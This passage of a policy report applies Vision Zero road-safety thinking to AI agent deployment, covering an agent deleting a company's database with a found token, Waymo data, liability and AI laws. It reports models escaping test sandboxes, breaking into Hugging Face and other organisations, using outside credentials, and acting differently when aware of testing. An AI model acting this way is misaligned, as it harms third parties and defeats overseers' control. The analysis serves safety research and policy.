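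Incident lists also lack a comparison group, so they can't show whether broad access causes incidents. Most of the cases above involved an agent with more access than it needed, but almost all the automated GitHub workflows in the study that Parkinson and colleagues cited also had excess privileges. If agents are similar, nearly every incident would involve excess access even if that access did not make incidents more likely.

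Researchers could test this by comparing deployments that had a damaging incident with similar ones that didn't. Suppose 90 of 100 deployments with an incident used a broad token. If 90 of 100 uneventful deployments did too, the token's breadth has no association with incidents. If only 50 of them did, the odds of an incident are

(90/10) ÷ (50/50) = 9

times as high with a broad token. The list of incidents is identical in both examples, and only the uneventful deployments tell them apart.

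Individual incidents can still support a narrower claim about what a limit would have done. If Railway's API had delayed deletions in April, the agent's request would not have destroyed the volume at once. This follows from how the software works, so it doesn't require a sample of incidents. The incident can't show how much total harm the delay will prevent, because an agent might cause a loss in another way, and customers who feel protected might give agents wider access.

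To measure total harm, researchers would have to compare losses before and after companies introduced limits. Neither Cyera nor the Cloud Security Alliance did this, and the tests of limits in earlier sections mostly used benchmarks, recorded runs or invented companies. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with automated checking comes closest, since it covers real use. But it counts harmful actions, not losses, and it doesn't compare deployments with and without an enforced limit. None of this evidence is as strong as Vadeby and Björketun's study of Swedish roads before and after barriers were installed.

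Railway may already have the records for such a study. It could compare permanent losses per 10,000 volume deletions before and after it introduced the delay. Losses from commands run inside databases, which the delay doesn't affect, could be the comparison group. If those losses stayed level while losses from deleted volumes fell, the delay would probably be the reason. Railway introduced the delay after an unusually bad week, so researchers would also have to correct for regression to the mean, as Vadeby and Björketun did.

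### Waymo and literal kinetic energy

Errors by Waymo's driverless taxis can physically injure people. Unlike the incident lists, the data on these taxis include the number of miles driven and a comparison group. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The analysis is the company's own, and its result depends on how well the human benchmark matches the places where the taxis drive.

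The 82% combines two effects. The rate of injury crashes is the rate of all crashes multiplied by the share of crashes that injure someone:

injury crashes per mile = crashes per mile × share of crashes with an injury

Waymo's rate of injury crashes, 0.18 times the human rate, doesn't show whether its cars crash much less often or do less harm when they crash. A car that crashed 82% less often than a human driver, and whose crashes were just as likely to cause injury, would have this rate. So would a car that crashed 40% less often and whose crashes were 70% less likely to cause injury, because 0.6 × 0.3 is also 0.18. The second car would make many more errors than the first but do less harm with each, as happened on Sweden's narrow roads after they got barriers.

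The record is also still too short to reliably compare deaths, Vision Zero's main concern. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause roughly three deaths over the same distance. With so few expected deaths, even a large difference could be due to chance.

Waymo's freeway service shows how a regulator can respond to errors that average performance doesn't reveal. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and that one had tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. A week later, its taxis were still operating on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

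A car travelling at 105 km/h has more than four times the kinetic energy of the same car at 50 km/h, so leaving the freeways removed the highest-energy errors. Freeways are normally safe at such speeds because barriers and separate lanes keep people and oncoming cars away. But workers may be standing on the road at a construction closure, and Tingvall and Haworth's table sets a limit of 30 km/h where a car can hit someone on foot. Several cars made the same mistake, which suggests a shared fault that could recur at other closures.

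The suspension reduced the harm that Waymo's software could cause by failing to recognise a closed road, but it did not make the software any better at recognising one. Most passengers kept their service while the company worked on the problem. However, the city cars can still hit pedestrians, and the software had other faults. By the end of November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no remedy, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

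## Dividing responsibility between developers, deployers and users

Waymo develops its driving software and runs the taxi service that uses it, so it is clearly responsible for fixing faults. Most agents depend on several companies. At PocketOS, Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent product, Railway hosted the data, and PocketOS created the token that the agent found. Each could have done something to prevent the loss, but could also blame the other three.

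### Vision Zero's three rules

The Swedish policy divides responsibility by three rules, which Tingvall and Haworth quote in full. In short:

1. Designers carry the ultimate responsibility for how people build, run and use the road system, and therefore for how safe it is.
2. Road users must follow the rules that the designers set.
3. If users don't know, accept or manage to follow those rules, or if people get hurt anyway, the designers must do more to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

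Drivers still have duties under the second rule. *Safe System*, part of a manual by the World Road Association (PIARC), says they should also stay alert and obey the law, and authorities can cancel the licences of serious offenders.

The third rule is the unusual one because it gives the designers more work when drivers break traffic rules. Under older traffic law, the inquiry more or less ended once it found a driver who had broken a rule. Under Vision Zero, if drivers keep speeding past a school, the police can fine them, but the road authority also has to find out why they speed and perhaps build speed humps. *How a Policy Innovation is Dashed by Interest Conflicts* (Belin and Tillgren, 2012) describes this as a chain of responsibility that starts and finishes with the designers.

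A car's driver both makes the errors and has the duty to follow the rules. With an AI agent, the model makes the errors, but the person who gives it a task has the duty to follow the rules, because the model cannot pay compensation or redesign an access token. The deployer is partly a user, because it has to follow the product's rules, and partly a designer, because it decides which credentials and files the agent can reach.

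### Blame and the next error

In *Responsibility ascriptions and Vision Zero*, Fahlquist (2006) distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which involves blame, from forward-looking responsibility, which philosophers also call *task responsibility* because it is a duty to get something done.

The job of preventing further accidents can fall to someone other than the person to blame. A court may convict a drunk driver who crosses the centre line and kills someone, but the conviction does little to protect people from the next drunk driver. The driver can't build a median barrier, but the road authority can, even if it broke no law. Similarly, an engineer who leaves an access token with broad permissions in a file may deserve blame but cannot change how the hosting company handles deletions for its other customers.

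Giving one party more responsibility need not reduce another's. If a company leaves a powerful access token in a file, and its hosting provider deletes data without any delay, either could have prevented the resulting loss on its own, so both remain responsible.

Compensation works differently, because the more of a loss the host pays, the less the customer bears. This may be why companies hesitate to accept a task, since they may fear that fixing a design will look like admitting fault and that they will then have to pay. Deciding who fixes the design separately from who pays lets a company make the repair while liability is still in dispute.

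People can also divide a task between them. Two engineers can take turns testing the backups, but they have to agree on who tests when, or each may assume that the other has run the test.

### Five parties and one deleted database

This section assigns developers, deployers and users the tasks that match what each controls, then applies that division to the PocketOS deletion. The division is original to this report.

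| Party | What it controls | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (Anthropic) | How often the model errs, and what customers know about its errors | Trained the model to stop and ask when a credential doesn't match |
| Maker of the agent product (Cursor) | The agent's tools, sandbox and approval steps | Stopped the agent from using credentials it finds in unrelated files |
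| Hosting provider (Railway) | What a token permits, and how fast a deletion takes effect | Offered a token for web domains only, and delayed deletion by every route |
| Deployer (PocketOS) | Which tokens, files and backups the agent can reach | Kept the token out of the agent's reach, and a recent backup with another company |
| User who set the task | The instructions, and what the agent gets to work on | Very little, since the job was routine and written rules already prohibited destructive commands |

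These changes would protect different numbers of people. If a host has 10,000 customers and 95% of them restrict their tokens correctly, 500 remain exposed. A delay built into the host's own service would protect those 500 too. A better model also helps every customer, but it only makes the error rarer. Of the changes in the table, the host's delay is therefore the most like a median barrier.

The host can't do everything, since it doesn't know which files a customer's agent can read. But the deployer can follow OpenAI's advice to use short-lived, single-task credentials only if the host offers them.

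The third rule still applies because Railway could have foreseen that many customers would choose the token that was easiest to create, even though Railway could fairly answer that they were already able to restrict their tokens. Railway eventually extended its deletion delay, as the rule requires, although it still disagreed with its customer about the tokens.

### What providers put in their terms

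OpenAI's enterprise guide holds the person or organisation that deployed an agent responsible for the outcome, but divides the daily work according to who runs the agent. A company that runs an agent on its own infrastructure manages the credentials and access controls itself. If a provider runs the platform, the provider does more of the work to secure the service and keep customers' data separate, but the company still decides who may use the agent, what the agent may access and when a person must approve an action. If the platform stores credentials, the provider must protect them and enforce their limits, while the company must restrict and check the access it grants.

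Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) place more responsibility on the individual user. Users are responsible for all "Actions", the steps the service takes on their behalf. The terms warn that actions may contain errors and tell users not to rely on them without checking independently. As far as the law allows, Anthropic limits its total liability to $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater, which is $120 for someone who pays $20 a month. Businesses that use Anthropic's programming interface have separate terms. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, for schools, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account.

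Both companies sell models, so they have an interest in placing responsibility on deployers and users. They also have a reasonable argument, because a model developer often can't see what a customer has connected to the agent. But nobody can check a deletion that takes nine seconds the way a user can check a draft email before sending it. A contract also binds only the people who signed it, and the drivers who arrived to collect their cars had never agreed to any AI company's terms.

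These documents mainly determine who is responsible for a loss. Vision Zero's third rule concerns what the designers do afterwards, and a company can limit the compensation it pays and still fix the design after every failure.

### Users as crumple zones

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI companies are repeating the mistake Nader saw in car makers, who blamed crashes on reckless drivers. They say these companies pass hard decisions down to operators and users and then treat a bad outcome as misuse.

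The paper borrows the term *moral crumple zone* from the researcher Madeleine Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the system's makers. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road. The automated system had failed to recognise her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues point out that people make poor backups for automation because their attention fades when they are not in control. They expect the same to happen to a nurse whose job becomes checking a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and the nurse misses it, the nurse takes the blame.

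When asked to approve an agent's actions, most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a clearly dangerous command through. A company that makes this approval its last safeguard could end up blaming an employee for missing something that most people miss.

Factory owners and machine designers blamed injuries on careless workers until engineers began to build safeguards into the machines. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 text that recommends designing machines so that work can't proceed until the worker takes the safe action. A car that won't start until the driver fastens the seat belt works the same way.

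The paper's historical argument draws only on disasters in which blame fell on the wrong people, or on too few of them, so it can't show how often this happens or how much harm a different division of responsibility would prevent. It also doesn't clear every operator of blame, because a person and a design can both be at fault.

### What the law requires

Four recent laws address the safety of the most capable models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU AI Act as generally requiring developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent verification. The table separates duties to limit harm from duties to disclose it.

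| Law | Limiting harm | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk, and secure the models | Document the model and report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers must follow their own safety framework | Publish the framework; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may die |
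| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers must follow their own safety framework | Publish the framework; report most incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large developers must follow their own safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit, both from 2028 | Publish the framework; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |

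The California deadlines come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* sets out New York's framework duty. Illinois's reporting deadlines are in Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and its 2028 start date is in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

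The state laws limit harm only indirectly, because the developer writes the framework it must follow. In Illinois, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a framework must cover subjects such as mitigations, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. The developer can still limit its obligations by making few commitments in the framework. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* concludes that regulators care less about dictating how companies achieve safety than about making them show publicly that they have considered the risks.

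Disclosure can still help if somebody acts on it. Kroll and colleagues warn that companies can produce documents as a ritual, and that irrelevant paperwork may hide a risk better than silence. An outside audit makes it harder to hide risks this way. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, Illinois requires such an audit, while California and New York do not, and it can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains that only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, so people harmed by a model can't sue under it. They may still have claims under other law, such as contract or negligence.

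All three state laws address much larger disasters than a deleted database. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A company can therefore comply fully while its customers' agents hold tokens that could ruin a small business. None of the laws requires a host to delay deletions or a deployer to restrict a token.

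The EU AI Act gives deployers duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment. These include following the provider's instructions and assigning people to oversee the system. A refund agent would normally fall outside that list. The older General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to the Safe System idea because it calls for organisations that handle personal data to be able to restore access to it promptly after an incident.

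Sweden never fully turned its principle into law either. A government inquiry reported in 2000 that the designers' duty to prevent traffic injuries was largely unregulated, although workplaces and other forms of transport had much clearer rules. It proposed a law on traffic responsibility, which the government never introduced. Belin and Tillgren followed the process until 2009 and found that Sweden had achieved only a minimal part of the goal. One reason was that everyone on the road would benefit, while the costs would fall on a few road administrators, who had good reason to resist.

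Sweden built its barriers without a general legal duty, but this is weak reassurance for AI because the road administration was a public body carrying out government policy, whereas AI companies have competitors and shareholders. In a 2005 study of engineers who designed trailers, Simone van der Burg and Anke van Gorp found that the engineers did not feel responsible for improving traffic safety beyond what the law required. Tingvall himself now suggests that road traffic may need "duty of care" legislation to protect people from poor design.

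### When everyone is responsible

An obvious objection to sharing a duty widely is that each party will leave it to the others. Sweden's definition of a system designer invites this problem. Belin and Tillgren note that it covers road authorities, car makers, driving schools and healthcare providers, and excludes almost no one except individual road users.

AI agents can show the same weakness when they work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and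 cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 were sent home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

Teams of agents chose safety less often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 but only about one with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix a problem they had noticed if it lay outside their own part. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than ordinary teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points and was no longer statistically significant.

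They then tried several remedies. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better, though results varied by model. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager.

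On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained less of them. The combined remedy also helped on this task, but only partly with Opus 4.6. All the models came from Anthropic, and agents in a simulated project differ from companies, which have contracts and lawyers. The study therefore can't show that naming a lead would work between Cursor and Railway, but it gives a reason to doubt that a general appeal to everyone's responsibility would.

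An agent acting as safety lead also needs wide access. Because it can change any file, it can do more damage than the coders around it. The deployer should compare that potential damage with the harm threshold before appointing one.

Developers, deployers and users can share safety work and still name who decides. Kroll and colleagues find that organisations with strong safety records spread safety duties widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision. Dutch road policy similarly separates the central government's ultimate responsibility from the operational responsibility for running the system, according to SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. No single body holds ultimate responsibility for AI agents, but OpenAI recommends that companies record an accountable owner for every deployment. For each limit, a reviewer could also name one person who must act if it fails. If a limit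 belongs to another company, the contract should name a contact there.

### Whether designers are asked for too much

The three rules can hold each party responsible for what it controls and could have foreseen. Designers have a good argument against making one company answer for every loss, since nobody could foresee everything a customer might do and a model developer can't inspect every token on every laptop. Anthropic never saw PocketOS's token, but it knows from a case in its own incident log that agents sometimes look for other credentials when one fails, so it is fair to demand that it work on that tendency.

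Cost is a more serious problem. Railway only had to extend an existing delay, but a small software maker may struggle to build a sandbox or a full set of narrow permissions. Customers also face higher prices or slower service, and some have good reasons to want data erased immediately. It seems reasonable to expect the most from designers when one change protects many customers, and to leave responsibility for unusual risks to the deployers who choose to take them.

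Some critics of Vision Zero also feared that drivers would take less care if designers took responsibility for safety. This probably depends on the safeguard. A system that handles part of the driving throughout a journey can make the driver less attentive. An alcohol interlock seems less likely to do so, because it tests the driver once, before the car starts, and does none of the driving. Agents may have a similar effect on their users. In Yan's study, people who had written permission rules in advance later approved more of the actions they had never requested. Users should still read what they approve, but designers should set limits that hold even when users approve actions without reading them.

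## Errors that deployment limits may not contain

A limit that stops a careless user can still fail against an agent that looks for a way past it, and some AI agents have searched for weaknesses in their limits. People can also come to harm while every limit works, for instance by following a model's bad advice.

### Agents that treat a limit as an obstacle

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI and two outside research firms published their findings in August. OpenAI concluded that the models had been trying to complete a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI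 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth case. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet without breaking out because a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected. A deployer can test a spending cap without running a model, and a similar test of this boundary could have revealed the open connection.

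The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident with Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did for such tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

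Nine in 43 is 21%. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts where it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The rates differ so much because they come from different models, tasks and surroundings, so neither can serve as a general estimate.

All these models were working on hacking exercises, and Anthropic's models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. An agent that issues refunds has less reason to attack anything. But the agent at PocketOS was doing routine work, and it did the same damage as if it had set out to get around a limit.

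### Willingness and ability

The chance that an agent gets past a limit depends on how often it tries and how often it succeeds:

P(breach) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Anthropic has measured something close to the first factor by putting models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Even at the lower rate, the chance of at least one breach over 100 independent scenarios of the same kind is 96%.

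The model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. Anthropic said little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so the rate in real work could be higher or lower than 3.1%. The trend is also not the same everywhere, since AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

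The second factor is rising quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident, failed every time.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the network and expected it to hold for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%, because 0.78^12 is about 0.05. The conditions also favoured the models, which had their safeguards switched off, faced no active defenders and started with extra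 access because of a setup error.

A newer model can therefore be riskier even if it tries to get past limits less often. Suppose an older model tries to get past a limit in 39% of scenarios and succeeds in 1% of its attempts. It breaches the limit in about 0.4% of scenarios. If a newer model tries in only 3.1% of scenarios but succeeds half the time, it breaches the limit in about 1.6%, roughly four times as often. These success rates are invented, and nobody has published both an attempt rate and a success rate for the same model and the same limit.

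Software limits are still worth having because most errors are not attacks on them. But a capable agent can sometimes get past them. Anthropic reports that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, an incident the company rated low severity. A reviewer of a highly capable agent could therefore calculate the blast radius twice, once with the sandbox working and once assuming the agent has left it. If the second figure exceeds the harm threshold, the deployer has to add another barrier that the agent cannot reach from the sandbox, or remove whatever makes the loss possible.

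### Harm through permitted outputs

Some agents can cause serious harm just by producing text. If an agent's permitted job is to advise or assess people, the damage happens when someone acts on a wrong answer.

Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud in a scandal over childcare benefits. According to Dobbe, the country's data protection agency found that officials had used a risk classification system and that the algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. The 26,000 figure covers the whole scandal, so it does not show how many families would have escaped accusation without the software. The classifications did harm only through the officials and procedures that turned them into debts.

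The authorities could still have limited the harm by requiring independent evidence before demanding money and postponing collection until a family had been able to appeal. The postponement would work like Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion takes effect. Dobbe similarly argues that the designers should have considered what a wrong classification would do to a family, and that proper legal protection would have been one of the safeguards.

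Advice to individuals is harder to limit because there may be no institution to check it before someone acts on it. A pharmacist may notice if a chatbot wrongly says that two medicines are safe together, but there may be nobody to correct it if it tells someone with chest pain to wait until morning. A software filter would have to detect that the advice was wrong, which the model itself failed to do.

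A deployer can block risky topics, but this also denies people useful answers. Suppose a health chatbot answers a million questions a day and gives seriously harmful advice once in 100,000 answers, or ten times a day. If the riskiest 5% of questions account for 60% of those errors, refusing them would prevent six harmful answers a day but leave 50,000 questions unanswered, including some from people who would have learned that they needed a doctor. For a chatbot like this, making the model more accurate may prevent more harm than any limit on its access.

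### Many small errors, or the same error everywhere

The harm threshold applies to a single error and the people it affects, so it can miss a large total harm spread across many users. If a shopping assistant makes ten million customers overpay by $3 each, they lose $30 million in total, but each can absorb the loss, and few would notice or complain. A company that runs such a service therefore needs a second threshold for total harm across its users. It also needs to check samples of the assistant's answers regularly, because each user sees only one small loss and can't detect the total.

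Errors that affect many deployers at once can delay recovery, because each deployer's recovery plan may depend on the same outside help. Suppose a hosting company can restore 50 databases a day. If its customers' agents delete five a day through unrelated mistakes, every customer gets help right away. If a faulty model update causes 1,000 deletions in an hour, the last customer waits 20 days. Each customer may have tested its recovery and found that it took an afternoon, but those tests would not have shown the delay when 1,000 databases need restoring at the same time.

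Deployment limits may depend on errors being spread out, much as emergency care depends on road crashes being spread out. Dobbe (2025) notes in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, lists market concentration and single points of failure among AI's systemic risks.

Model developers can reduce the risk of many deployments failing together by releasing updates in stages, and hosts can practise restoring service to many customers at once. Deployers can keep a way to do essential work manually. Using several models may help less than expected, since different models often make the same errors. An individual deployer can't see how many others depend on the same model or host. Only the suppliers, or a regulator with access to their records, could estimate the combined loss.

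### People who install no limits

A deployer chooses the limits on its agent, and a criminal deployer won't choose any that would hinder the crime. Laws on frontier models mostly place duties on large developers, and someone planning a fraud is unlikely to assess how much damage their agent could do.

If a criminal uses a model on a company's servers, the company can watch for misuse and close the account. It can't do this with an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that monitoring and user limits don't reliably work on such models, because they depend on controlling access. Developers can instead try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found that the filtering worked,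 but that its effects might not last if someone trained the model further.

Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the newer gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. This range is an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

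Protection against these users has to come from their possible victims and from the services they need. A bank can delay unusual transfers whichever model wrote the fraudulent email, and a company can fix a flaw in its software before an attacker finds it. Similarly, bollards in front of a pedestrian square stop a car whether the driver has lost control or is attacking on purpose. AISI sees the months before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare by using the strongest closed models.

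This is still a way to make failures survivable, but many more people have to do the work. A deployer can restrict one agent in an afternoon, whereas a country would have to strengthen the defenses of every hospital, water company and small business that an attacker might target. Those that can't afford it would remain exposed.

### Accidents without a faulty part

A review of each agent separately can miss accidents caused by their interactions. Nancy Leveson's work on system safety starts from the observation that a system can be unsafe even if every part is reliable. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was probably lost in 1999 because its landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded. The legs' designers expected this signal, but the software treated it as a landing, as its requirements allowed, and switched off the engines while the craft was still in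 the air.

Agents could interact in a similar way. Suppose a pharmacy chain has one agent that raises prices when stock is low and another that orders less when sales are slow. A late delivery leaves the chain short of an allergy medicine, so the first agent raises its price. Sales fall, so the second agent cuts the next order. Stock stays low, so the first agent raises the price again. Both agents follow their instructions and stay within their limits for each price change and each order, but patients eventually cannot buy the medicine.

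Dobbe's 2022 chapter gives four conditions, taken from Leveson, for controlling a process safely. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of how it works. The pharmacy's ordering agent can't observe why sales have slowed and wrongly treats slow sales as a sign that people don't need the medicine. Neither agent's goal includes keeping patients supplied.

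The human part of a system can matter too. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown, died. According to the US investigators Dobbe quotes, Autopilot was not designed to identify a crossing truck, and its design let the driver disengage for long periods. The investigators also found that both drivers made errors. But checking that Autopilot met its specification would not have revealed the danger, because the specification did not cover that situation.

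The remedy is to set constraints for the whole system and enforce them separately from its parts. The pharmacy could require at least two weeks' supply of every essential medicine and prevent any price rise while stock is below that level. This would break the loop even if nobody had foreseen its cause.

Finding all the necessary constraints is much harder because agents can interact in so many combinations. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950, not counting larger groups or the people who work with them. Dobbe's 2025 brief calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because safety depends on where and how people use a system. That is a good argument against certifying a model as safe for every purpose. But a pharmacy can still analyse its own system, and Dobbe wants people to manage safety at that level.

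### Resilience or alignment

People draw different conclusions from these weaknesses about how much protection deployment limits can provide. Some argue that society should rely mainly on limits and on *resilience*, the ability to withstand failures and recover. Others argue that developers must not build a sufficiently capable system unless they can align it, so that it reliably pursues what people intend.

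The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change things in the world. People decide how much power to give a system, and organisations usually increase it slowly because they have to reorganise their work and because errors in important tasks can have serious consequences. The slow pace gives them time to discover failures while the damage is still small.

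Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that aligning a model would be enough to prevent misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email often can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, because the difference lies outside the conversation. Email filters and banks are better placed to stop the fraud. They add that resilience helps whether AI progress is fast or slow. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies, by contrast, could make everyone depend on those companies never failing.

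In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that safeguards might not contain a model much more capable than people. Developers don't directly choose a model's goals when they train it, so it may develop goals nobody intended. A model that capable could anticipate the safeguards and behave well until it was able to defeat them. Road engineers could learn from crashes because each one killed only a few people, but a failure by such a model might leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want development to stop before anyone builds one.

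The Safe System rule partly supports their argument. A reviewer has to reject a system, however useful, if nobody can put an upper limit on what it might do, as with the trading agents whose losses had no limit. Deployment limits may also come too late. The break-ins disclosed in 2026 happened during testing, before any customer could restrict the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the premise that a system could become so powerful without earlier failures exposing it. But in November 2025 they published a joint article with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. Both groups accepted that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI able to do nearly all human work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

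Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to turn into power slowly, and they expect early warning from failures small enough to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to escape any limit people can build, possibly without any warning people could act on.

The events of 2026 partly support each view. Agents got past a boundary that OpenAI had meant to hold, and the Astra models compromised AISI's hardest network the first time AISI tested them. But the known damage was limited, the companies investigated it, and Mythos 5.2 tried to leave its sandbox much less often than Mythos 5. None of this shows what would happen with a system far more capable than its designers, the case that matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares.

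Anthropic relies on both alignment and deployment limits. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to run throughout a model without anyone knowing. If it did, the report considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report is more confident about containing misalignment that is already known or that appears only in some contexts, so Anthropic depends most on alignment to prevent the pervasive, undetected kind.

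People who trust resilience and people who think alignment must come first could both support a spending cap for an agent that issues refunds. They would disagree about whether to run a model that might be able to break into the payment company and remove the cap. Those who trust resilience could run it with little access, several independent barriers and a tested way to recover. Those who put alignment first would want evidence about the model's goals before running it at all, and current tests may not provide that evidence if the model can tell it is being tested.
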